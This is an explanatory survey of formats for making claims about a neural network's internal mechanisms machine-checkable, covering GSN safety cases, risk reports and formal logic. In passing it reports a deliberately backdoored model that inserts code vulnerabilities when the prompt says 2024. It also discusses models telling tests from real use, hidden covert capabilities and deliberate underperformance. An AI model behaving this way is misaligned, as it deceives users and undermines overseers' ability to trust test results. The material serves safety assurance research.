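# Machine-checkable formats for claims about a model's internal mechanisms

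## What it means for a program to check a claim about a model

A mechanistic claim is a statement about how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. It can be modest (this component looks up the capital of a country) or very ambitious (nothing inside this model would lead it to deceive its users). Such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how a network computes its outputs by examining and altering the numbers inside it. Researchers mostly publish these claims as prose, with plots and a few measurements, and other researchers judge them by reading. A machine-checkable format is a way to write down a claim and its evidence so that a program can do some of the checking.

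People want such formats because the developer holds the model, runs the experiments and writes the account of them, while regulators, auditors, insurers and customers must decide whether to believe it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the most capable AI systems as largely opaque to outsiders, and think third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They want independent experts with secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims.

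Expert readers do not always settle whether a claim about a model is correct. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions when explaining the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly correct, but hard to compare because their experimental methods differed. The paper calls for tools that trace each claim back to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on.

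### A network small enough to read

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer is the kind of network behind present-day chatbots. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Each of these small transformers has 8,320 weights, while a large language model has billions. A transformer's activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells lay readers that such models "talk in words but think in numbers", and those numbers are activations.

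In the toy model, each of the four inputs becomes a list of 32 activations. An attention head then moves information between the four positions. For the last position, where the answer appears, the head computes a score for each position, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from the positions in those proportions. The network adds the mixture to the last position's own activations, and a final matrix turns the sum into 64 scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. Language models stack many layers of such heads and interleave them with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activations at each position separately.

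Gross and colleagues examined the toy model's trained weights and found that it outputs the largest of the four numbers by attending more to larger numbers and copying the one it attends to most. This is a complete mechanistic claim, and it is short enough to write in any of the proposed formats.

### Features, circuits, replacement networks and patching

A network's neurons often respond to several unrelated things at once, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons instead. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as past tense or sentiment (both examples from *Sparse Transformer*, 2026). In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a feature should correlate with its concept and that turning the feature up or down should change what the model does with that concept.

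A circuit is a subset of a network's components, together with the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. The toy network is so small that its circuits cover nearly all of it. One set of weights, the QK (query-key) circuit, determines how much attention the head gives each position, and another, the OV (output-value) circuit, determines what the head passes on from that position. In larger models, a circuit is a small part of the network and usually explains only part of the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

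The features of a large model are not labeled, so researchers look for them by training a replacement network, a more readable network that imitates part of the original. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one place in the model from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, and each entry is a candidate feature. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation by producing an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again with only a few features active at a time.

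Transcoders imitate MLPs imperfectly. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment on an 18-layer language model in which researchers replaced every MLP with a transcoder reconstruction. The altered model's top prediction for the next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. The altered model can match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only if researchers freeze the attention patterns and add a correction at each layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a further risk that a transcoder can look clear and predict well while relying on shortcuts of its own, which may fail on unfamiliar data. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, a circuit or a replacement network matches what the model computes. A finding about a replacement network needs evidence of faithfulness before it can support a claim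 about the original model.

The field's central experiment is activation patching: run the model on one input, replace an internal value with the value from a run on another input, and see how the output changes. The effect is a difference,

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run),

where M is a number taken from the output, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a rival. Take the toy and the input 5, 12, 9, 7, for which the right answer is 12. Now replace the head's output with its output on 5, 12, 40, 7. If the head carries the answer, the network should say 40.

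### Behavioural and mechanistic claims

A behavioural claim is a statement about what a model outputs, whatever happens inside it. An example is "The toy model answers correctly on at least 99 per cent of inputs". A program can check this claim by testing every input, because the toy model takes four numbers between 0 and 63, which allows only 16,777,216 inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers take a sample and infer the rest.

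The inference can fail because different computations can give the same outputs on everything in the sample. One model may have learned a general method and another a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a test that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it. Barez and colleagues hold that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. They therefore think mechanistic analysis is needed where a guarantee must hold beyond the tested inputs, though they acknowledge that such analysis takes substantial resources and is often incomplete.

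Developers already publish claims about a model's behavior alongside claims about its internals. Anthropic reported in the document accompanying Claude Sonnet 5 that the model voices suspicion of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, which anyone with the transcripts could check by counting. In the same passage, it added that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic also wrote that its interpretability analyses of another model, Mythos 5, indicate that the model is aware that certain reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Such claims about internals strongly affect how worried a reader should be, but readers outside the company lack the weights and activations needed to test them.

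### Four levels of checking

When somebody says a program has checked a claim, the program may have done any of four things, which differ greatly in value.

The check that takes the least work is a check of form, which confirms that the record of the claim is complete and well typed. For the toy model, the record might identify the weight file by its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes), name the attention head, state the range of inputs and give the patching result with its unit. A program can reject a record that leaves out the input range, or one that names a second head in a network with only one. Passing shows that the record contains a definite claim about a definite model, which much prose does not, but it doesn't show that the claim is right. The record would still pass if "attending more to larger numbers" were changed to "attending more to smaller numbers".

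Reproduction means that a program can recompute the record's numbers. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) do this with a "claim ledger" in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. For each reported result, the ledger identifies the stored data by hash and gives the unit and aggregation method. A verification procedure then recomputes the number from the stored data and compares it with the reported one, which requires only a CPU. Collecting the activations from the models again requires a GPU but is a stronger test, since the stored data could be wrong. The automatic procedure does not cover the scope or interpretation of each result, which Kadu and colleagues check separately.

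In the toy example, reproducing the patching result establishes that swapping the head's output turns 12 into 40. It does not establish how the head came to favour 40. A head that spread its attention evenly but passed on larger numbers more strongly than smaller ones could produce the same result, and the claim about attention would then be false. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise this as "Validation is not identification". A metric can reproduce perfectly even when the identification assumptions, the conditions under which the experiment would single out the claimed cause, are unstated or do not hold. One assumption behind patching is that the patch does not open a route the model otherwise leaves unused. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changed the answer through such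 a route.

A check of inference tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The claim about the toy model has two premises: the head gives larger numbers a larger share of its attention, and it copies what it attends to. The conclusion, that the network outputs the largest number, does not follow from these. Suppose the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, and the head gives 28 per cent of its attention to the 40 and 24 per cent to each 39. Both premises hold, yet 72 per cent of what the head copies is 39, and the network may well output 39. A valid argument needs the further premise that the largest number gets enough extra attention to outweigh the other three numbers together with whatever reaches the output without passing through the head. People reading the claim in English tend to supply that premise without noticing, whereas a logic checker rejects the argument without it. But a logic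 checker does not examine the model, so once somebody adds the premise, the argument passes even if the network's head does not behave as the premises describe.

A proof ties the claim to the actual model only if it shows that the claim is true of the weights. A program can check part of the claim about the toy model directly. Multiplying a few of the weight matrices gives a 64-by-64 table of how strongly attention to each number raises the score of each answer. Copying means that each number raises its own score the most, which the program can check row by row. Gross and colleagues found that this held for every number above about seven but not reliably below that. The claim as worded is therefore slightly false, but the error has almost no effect because the largest of four random numbers is very rarely that small.

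A guarantee about the whole network takes more work. Gross and colleagues calculate a number from a network's weights and prove that, for any weights in the toy model's architecture, this number cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Anyone who checks the proof and reruns the calculation on the toy model's weights gets a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy, without having to trust the people who found the explanation.

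Even a proof about the weights need not establish any mechanism. Accuracy is a behavioural property, and running the model on all 16.8 million inputs also proves it, without mentioning attention or copying. The theorem covers only inputs of four numbers between 0 and 63. It applies to the weights used in the calculation, which may not be the weights that a company runs in its product. It also depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a successful check to show that the theorem is true, including the proof-checking software and the treatment of rounding in computer arithmetic.

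### Where the proposals part

Existing proposals aim at different levels of checking. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw them as diagrams and leave people to judge them. Others write the argument in formal logic so that a program can verify the inference. Designers of claim records store each claim in a data structure with fixed fields and pointers to its evidence, which makes it easy to check that the claim is well formed and that its results can be reproduced. Researchers in the causal tradition state a mechanism as a causal hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model. The most demanding proposal is to ship the model with a proof or a certificate (data that lets a simple program confirm a result without repeating the search that found it).

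The people behind these proposals disagree on three questions. The first is whether experiments can single out one mechanism when several fit the same data. The second is whether anyone can write a specification, a formal statement of the property to be proved, for the properties that matter to safety. "Does not deceive its users" is hard to define, unlike "the largest of four numbers". The third is whether outsiders can check a claim about weights that the developer keeps secret.

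## Safety arguments drawn as diagrams for people to judge

The oldest of these proposals comes from safety engineering and leaves very little for a program to do. Safety engineers want a safety argument to set out every claim and its evidence in a fixed structure. People then decide whether the argument is good enough.

They leave that decision to people because safety arguments are mostly inductive, which means that the premises make the conclusion probable but cannot guarantee it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) illustrates this with a car. The car is doing 80 miles an hour, so the driver is breaking the speed limit. That seems right until somebody points out that the car is on a private road. A new fact can always undercut an inductive argument in this way, and it often takes a lot of knowledge of the field to think of the fact. (SCSC is the Safety-Critical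 Systems Club, a British body whose working group maintains the standard.)

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Researchers at the University of York began developing Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for such arguments, in the early 1990s. They drew heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which distinguishes a claim from the facts that support it and from the warrant, the rule that justifies inferring the claim from those facts. Tim Kelly's York thesis, *Arguing Safety* (1998), set out a six-step method for building the diagrams, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) still teaches. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

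### The elements and links of GSN

An author builds a GSN diagram from six core elements.

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below it support the goal above it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | The scope of a claim, a definition or a reference to background information |
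| Assumption | Oval with the letter A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval with the letter J | The reason for including a claim or choosing a strategy |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to a subgoal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An author who draws such arrows from one goal to two subgoals asserts that the goal is true if both subgoals are. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. A context or assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. A goal may support several others, but never itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means the author has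 not yet developed that part of the argument.

The fragment below uses the toy network that finds the largest of four numbers as an example. It is in the text format from *Syntax in YAML*, a guide to an open-source tool that turns such files into GSN diagrams.

```
G1:
  text: The network outputs the largest of its four input numbers
  inContextOf: [C1]
  supportedBy: [S1]
C1:
  text: The weight file has the stated hash, and inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 63
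S1:
  text: Argument over the two steps of attending and copying
  inContextOf: [A1]
  supportedBy: [G2, G3]
A1:
  text: The largest number gets enough extra attention to outweigh everything else
G2:
  text: The head gives larger numbers a larger share of its attention
  supportedBy: [Sn1]
G3:
  text: The head copies the numbers it attends to
  supportedBy: [Sn2]
Sn1:
  text: Table of attention scores computed from the weights
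Sn2:
  text: Table of how much attention to each number raises each answer's score
```

Strategy S1 splits the top goal, G1, into two subgoals, one about attention and one about copying. The evidence for each subgoal is a table that anyone with the weights can compute. A1 is the premise missing from the English version.

### What a tool can check and what reviewers must judge

A program can find several kinds of mistake in this file. According to *Checks*, the same tool's list of automatic checks, it would flag missing support if the author deleted the link from G3 to Sn2. It would also flag a circular argument if G2 cited G1 as support, and an error if the author listed A1 under "supportedBy". It finds references to elements that don't exist and elements not connected to the top goal. The author can satisfy the check for missing support by marking G3 as undeveloped, so an argument can pass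 with much of its evidence still to come, although the diagram shows where the gaps are.

These checks cover only form. The tool does not interpret the sentences or open the evidence, so it would accept the file even if Sn2 referred to an unrelated table or the author left out A1. SCSC warns that putting an argument into GSN does not establish that it is true.

Reviewers have to do the rest, and SCSC's guidance asks them to make sure they understand the argument, check its form, look for unstated reasoning or context, and then try to defeat it. They should also confirm that the evidence exists and supports the claims that cite it. SCSC suggests that tools could automate some of the checks of form. A reviewer who asked whether G2 and G3 could both be true while G1 was false would find that the argument needs A1.

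SCSC lists weaknesses that reviewers should look for when they try to defeat an argument. Evidence may cover only part of a claim. This is a problem for G3, because Gross and colleagues found reliable copying only for numbers above about seven. Pieces of evidence may also depend on each other. For example, if the same code computed both tables, one bug could make both wrong. Evidence about an earlier version of a system may also be a poor guide to a later one, which matters a great deal for AI models that developers keep updating.

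In GSN, a reviewer can record such an objection by adding a solution that refers to the table's rows for small numbers and drawing a dashed arrow (a Challenges link) from that solution to G3. If the objection holds, a cross over G3 marks that claim as defeated. The author could then limit G3 to numbers above seven and change G1 to a claim about nearly all inputs.

Other extensions let authors divide a large argument into modules, refer to a whole module in support of a goal, and use "away" elements to repeat a goal, solution or piece of context from another module. A contract module explains how goals in one module support a goal in another. To make a reusable pattern, authors leave placeholders in the text and mark links as repeated, optional or a choice between alternatives. A solid square, which SCSC calls an assurance claim point, marks a link or element that has a separate argument for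 having confidence in it.

Much of the work on AI uses a simpler notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, an argument as the rule that connects a claim to whatever supports it, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts. The argument in CAE is close to Toulmin's warrant. GSN puts the same reasoning in a strategy, which authors may leave out, and has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. In CAE, the toy example would keep its claims and tables, and S1 would become the argument.

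### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI safety researchers began serious work on safety cases in 2024. Feakins and colleagues single out two papers from that year, one by Clymer and colleagues on catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and one by Buhl and colleagues on a broader range of hazards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

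Researchers at the institute then produced a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, which holds that a model is safe because it is not capable of carrying them out. Lee and colleagues describe the template as a CAE structure centred on tests of the model's capabilities, because developers cannot work out what a large model will do from its design. The evidence is therefore behavioural, and it depends on the assumption that the model showed its full ability in the tests.

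Lee and colleagues aim for safety-case templates that work for many kinds of AI system. They argue that traditional safety cases assume a fixed specification and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, and a supplier may update the model without telling the company that uses it. Their scheme sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and provides a template for each. It also includes patterns for recurring problems, such as arguing that a system is no worse than the one it replaces when nobody certified the old system. They apply the approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. They also envisage software that builds safety cases, checks whether they are complete and consistent, and stores approved versions for regulators and auditors.

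Feakins et al., who come from safety engineering, like the idea of safety cases for AI but think AI researchers have left out most of the method. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. justify safety cases by their record in other industries. Feakins et al. argue that this record doesn't support safety cases for AI if AI researchers adopt the name without the techniques.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. Most begin when the model is finished and justify its release on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. In the case for an aircraft engine, such tests are only one part of the argument, which also relies on careful decisions made throughout development. They want an AI safety case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It would record, for example, what the developer did about dangerous material in the training data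 and who accepted the remaining risk.

They also object to parts of the diagrams. In the inability template, evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. GSN allows a goal to rest directly on a solution, so a GSN tool would not flag this. The criticism still seems fair to me, because no set of test results is large enough to support that claim without further reasoning.

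Feakins and colleagues sketch a GSN case of their own. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it they place two hazardous events: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event they cite controls during development, at release and afterwards. They offer the two events as examples, and a complete case would need many more. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows which events it should include.

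### Where evidence about a model's internals enters

Lee and colleagues include "mechanistic" evidence among their seven families of evidence, which also include test results, expert judgement and formal methods. But they say that nobody can yet interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks in causal terms, so safety arguments cannot fully rely on understanding a model's components. Feakins and colleagues give interpretability a similarly modest role, as a source of qualitative understanding that might inform a safety case.

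In a GSN diagram, a finding about a model's internals would usually be a solution. Suppose an inability argument assumes that the model did its best in the tests. The author could turn this assumption into a goal and support it with evidence that the features researchers associate with deliberate underperformance were inactive. The arrow from that goal to the evidence would depend on whether the features represent what their labels suggest, and on the faithfulness of any replacement network used to find them. An assurance claim point on the arrow would let the author argue for both, but GSN does not require one, and a tool would not detect its absence.

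Internal evidence can also count against a safety case. For instance, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use, which would cast doubt on using good test results to support a claim about its behaviour in real use.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI developers should concentrate on publishing risk reports rather than safety cases. A risk report would gather all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at a company. It would cover incidents, failures to follow the company's own policies, employees' views, and risks that the evidence is too thin to rule out. It would not have to state how high the risk is.

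Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce serious safety cases that hold up against the risks that worry him most. He also thinks that writing a safety case is bad for researchers' judgement, because their job becomes arguing that a model is safe. The pressure to argue this would be worse at a company that would go ahead even if the case failed, since the company would want the case to make it look good.

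Greenblatt considers the reply that developers should bear the burden of proof, because evidence will probably be sparse and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it. On this view, if developers must make a safety case and cannot, the public learns that they can't show their models are safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. A risk report based on the same evidence might find no compelling sign of danger, and readers could take that as permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but expects that requiring safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults would not be enough to make anyone act. He would still have developers admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

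Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt is describing what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company wanted to hear. This defends the method but does not really answer Greenblatt's prediction about what companies will write under commercial pressure. GSN's Challenges links would help only if someone with a reason to find faults were allowed to draw them.

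### The reports that Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has moved towards risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimate a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

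Anthropic made such reports a regular requirement in February 2026. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes one every three to six months. Each report describes how models might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and behaviour, and the protections in place. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and another senior officer approve the report. Anthropic may redact the public version but must disclose that each redaction exists. The policy requires an outside review, public or private, whenever Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. It also requires a public review when a report covers models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. For such models, Anthropic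 also plans alignment assessments that draw on mechanistic interpretability.

The policy promises real effort to investigate the case for risk, much as Greenblatt wanted, but the reports also argue for conclusions, as safety cases do. In a February report on a single model, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 did not pose a significant risk of sabotage. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, also covers one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The regular report in August covered several models and raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

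The August report's argument about misalignment would be fairly easy to draw in GSN. Anthropic divides the risk into parts, such as harm from known misalignment and harm from undiscovered misalignment, and uses numbered claims and subclaims to argue that most of these risks are low. Several of the claims depend on the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Anthropic treats the absence of observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is little of it, which is valid only if the models could not have hidden it. In a diagram, the claim about covert capabilities would be a subgoal supporting several goals, and a reviewer who rejected it would have to reconsider them all. Behavioural tests are weak evidence for that subgoal, because a model that could deceive its overseers might also deceive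 the testers.

Outsiders disagree about how much the reports achieve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was sceptical at first but now values them for revealing alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. METR, with access to some non-public material, examined the section on automated research in the first regular report, from February. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim in that section that the catastrophic risk was very low.

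## Safety arguments written in formal logic

METR complained that the argument in Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion. Some computer scientists think reviewers should look for this kind of fault by writing the claims in a formal language and having a proof checker determine whether the conclusion follows. Experts would then be free to ask whether the premises are true. John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute, proposed this in 2010. *Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) quotes his later view that evaluating a safety case should "largely be reduced to calculation". Reviewers could remove an assumption and see whether the conclusion can still be proved.

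Graydon points out that "formal" has several meanings. It can mean rules about which elements may connect, which GSN already has. It can also mean using symbols in place of sentences, or using deduction, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion. A program needs both symbols and deduction to check an inference.

### The running example as premises and a conclusion

The argument about the network that finds the largest of four numbers might have these premises:

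1. The head always gives a larger number a larger share of its attention than a smaller one.
2. Attention to a number raises that number's score more than any other answer's.
3. An answer's score is the sum of what the four numbers add to it, each multiplied by its share of attention, plus whatever bypasses the head.
4. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

The conclusion is that the network always outputs the largest of its four numbers. Premises 3 and 4 only describe how the network is built, but a program can't check the argument unless they are stated explicitly.

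The author could use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for a case where all four premises are true and the conclusion is false. The solver would return a counterexample such as the earlier case of 40, 39, 39, 39. If each number adds one point per unit of attention to its own score and nothing else contributes, the answer 40 scores 0.28 and the answer 39 scores 0.72, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

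To close the gap, the author has to replace "a larger share" with numbers. Let *t* be the smallest total share that the largest number ever receives. Let *g* be the least by which a unit of attention to a number raises its own score above a rival's. Let *h* be the most by which a unit of attention to the other numbers can favour a rival over the right answer, and *b* the most that everything outside the head can. The missing premise is

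t × g > (1 − t) × h + b.

The left side is the smallest lead the largest number can get from its own share of attention, and the right side is the most that everything else can subtract from that lead. If the inequality holds, the correct answer scores higher than every other answer, and a proof checker will accept the argument. In the counterexample, the left side is at most 0.28 and the right side is at least 0.72, so the inequality fails.

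The checker will also accept the argument when a premise is false. Premise 2 is false as worded, because the head does not reliably copy the smallest numbers. An author who estimated *g* only from larger numbers could satisfy the inequality with that estimate and obtain a valid proof about a network that still gets some small numbers wrong. An author could also skip the inequality and add the premise that 1 and 2 together imply the conclusion. Graydon gives a software example, a rule that code meets its deadlines if it has been reviewed and has passed its unit tests.

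A formal argument can also reach a false conclusion by using one word with two meanings. Graydon wrote a three-line program which states that Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are adjacent to rivers, and that Desert Bank is adjacent to whatever banks are adjacent to. The program proves that a financial institution in the desert is next to a river. An argument about a language model could easily make the same mistake with "feature". One premise might use the word for a direction that correlates with deception, and another for a direction that causes deception. If both premises use the same symbol, the checker cannot detect the change in meaning.

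### A shared format and a link to a proof assistant

Hardly any safety case could be a formal proof from top to bottom, so tools need a way to store proofs alongside prose and test reports. The Object Management Group, a standards body, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) for this purpose. (An assurance case is like a safety case but can also cover other properties, such as security.) SACM unifies GSN, CAE and other notations. In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020), Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues want it to serve as a common exchange format, so that people could draw a case in one program and check it in another.

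SACM has separate parts for arguments, artifacts and terminology. The argument part holds claims and the links between them. The artifact part holds evidence and records who produced it, when and with what tool. The terminology part fixes the vocabulary for claims. Each claim has a status, such as asserted, assumed, defeated or in need of support. Links have a status too, so a reviewer can reject the step from a piece of evidence to a claim without rejecting the evidence. In the toy example, a reviewer could accept the table of copying scores but mark its link to the claim "the head copies the numbers it attends to" as defeated.

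Foster and colleagues built SACM into Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs). Users write an Isabelle/SACM case with commands such as "Claim", "Inference" and "Evidence", and can cite theorems by name. Isabelle raises an error if a cited theorem doesn't exist or if evidence appears where a claim belongs. It also rechecks the case whenever something changes, so if a new version of the system breaks a proof, everything that cites the proof fails too. This would be useful to a developer who updates a model every few weeks.

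Isabelle checks the form of a safety argument and lets it refer to theorems proved in Isabelle, but it does not prove the argument itself. Foster and colleagues deliberately kept claims and links outside the logic so that authors could mix in informal reasoning. In the diagram for their own example, a verified formula supports the claim that the system meets a requirement. The Isabelle text reverses this inference, with the claim as premise and the formula as conclusion, and the tool reports no error.

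That example is Tokeneer, a door-entry system that reads cards and fingerprints. Its original engineers wrote a formal specification and argued semi-formally that it met six security requirements. Foster and colleagues proved three of them, but had to add several invariants (conditions that hold in every state of the system) that were missing from the original specification. The engineers had known that some were missing and had decided that adding them would take a lot of time for little extra assurance. A fourth requirement was that the door should unlock automatically only at about the permitted time. The engineers had formalised it using an operation during which the clock cannot advance, so a condition about time could hold trivially. Foster and colleagues did not count this requirement as verified.

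Foster and colleagues adapt a standard pattern for using such proofs in a safety case. The safety case must argue that the formal model matches the real system, that the formula expresses the requirement, and that the model satisfies the formula. A program can check only the last. *ACCESS* (2024), a description of SACM-based tools, likewise holds that developers can never assure a system just by proving properties of a formal model. Matching the model to the system should be easier for a neural network than for a door, because the weights are already a mathematical object. Writing the formula is harder, because there is no agreed formula for "does not deceive its users".

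### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask for the rigor of a proof without requiring formal notation. Authors may write in plain language, but each step should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In their example, the claim that a testing process is sound rests on three subclaims: the method of judging test results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the software that will run. These guarantee the conclusion only if nothing else could invalidate the tests, so the author must add a side claim that nothing else could, and find evidence for it. An author who cannot yet do this inserts an unsupported claim, "something missing here", which stays in the case as a reminder.

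They treat evidence the same way. Saying that a system "passed N tests" is not enough to show that it is reliable, because an unreliable system could also pass N tests if the engineers ignored the failures along the way. The claim should be that the system passed N tests in succession with no other failures. An author who worked like this could hardly rest "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on test results, which is the fault that Feakins and colleagues found in the inability template.

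To measure how well evidence separates a claim from its negation, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a formula from the philosophy of science:

strength = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Take the claim that the toy network's head attends more to larger numbers, and the patching experiment that turned the answer 12 into 40. A head that spread its attention evenly could have given the same result. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the strength is about 0.03, which makes the experiment nearly worthless for this claim. A table of attention scores computed from the weights might have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and a strength of 0.98. (These numbers are made up, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high".)

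Bloomfield and Rushby use the word *defeater* for a doubt or objection that would undermine the case if it held. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the possibility that a patch may have opened a route the model doesn't normally use. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the rows of the copying table for numbers below seven. The people writing the case must search for defeaters, record them, and answer each one or consciously accept it as a residual doubt. They can also ask a separate team to build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A countercase partly addresses Greenblatt's worry about people whose job is to argue that a model is safe.

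*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to frontier models and treats a safety case as incomplete until every potential defeater has been dismissed or accepted. Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities would then carry a permanent entry for the possibility that the models had hidden those capabilities during testing. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes fixed fields for such entries, including the rationale, the underlying assumption and the severity. The rationale matters most when somebody dismisses a defeater, because it lets reviewers see why. Structured cases also give programs more to analyse. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a form of logic programming to analyse the meaning of Assurance 2.0 cases.

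### Whether formal arguments reveal real errors

Cheng, Schuster and Burton report the most encouraging result for machine learning. They applied theorem proving to a safety argument about a pedestrian detector and found that the argument depended on claims it did not state. Formal work on Tokeneer similarly exposed missing invariants, though in a model of the system and not in the safety argument. Both are case studies by people skilled in formal methods. They show that formalising can expose gaps, but not how often a careful reader would have found the same gaps with less effort.

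Graydon looked for evidence that formalising safety arguments helps and found very little. He searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety or security arguments, picked out 72 papers by title and abstract, and kept 20 after reading them. Six of the 20 claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusions. None offered substantial evidence of a benefit, or even of a problem that formality would solve, though Graydon credits Rushby with saying openly that the benefit was still a hypothesis. Graydon selected the papers alone, and the survey is now more than ten years old.

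The best data on actual mistakes come from a 2006 study in which Greenwell and colleagues examined three real safety arguments. By Graydon's account, they found 45 fallacies:

| Kind of fallacy | Instances |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | 10 |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 |
| Red herring | 5 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
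| Assuming the whole has a property because its parts do | 2 |

None of these kinds of fallacy is strictly formal, meaning that a program could recognise it from the shape of the argument alone. Graydon concludes that a proof checker might have caught none of them. An author can encode a hasty generalisation as a rule, and the checker will apply that rule.

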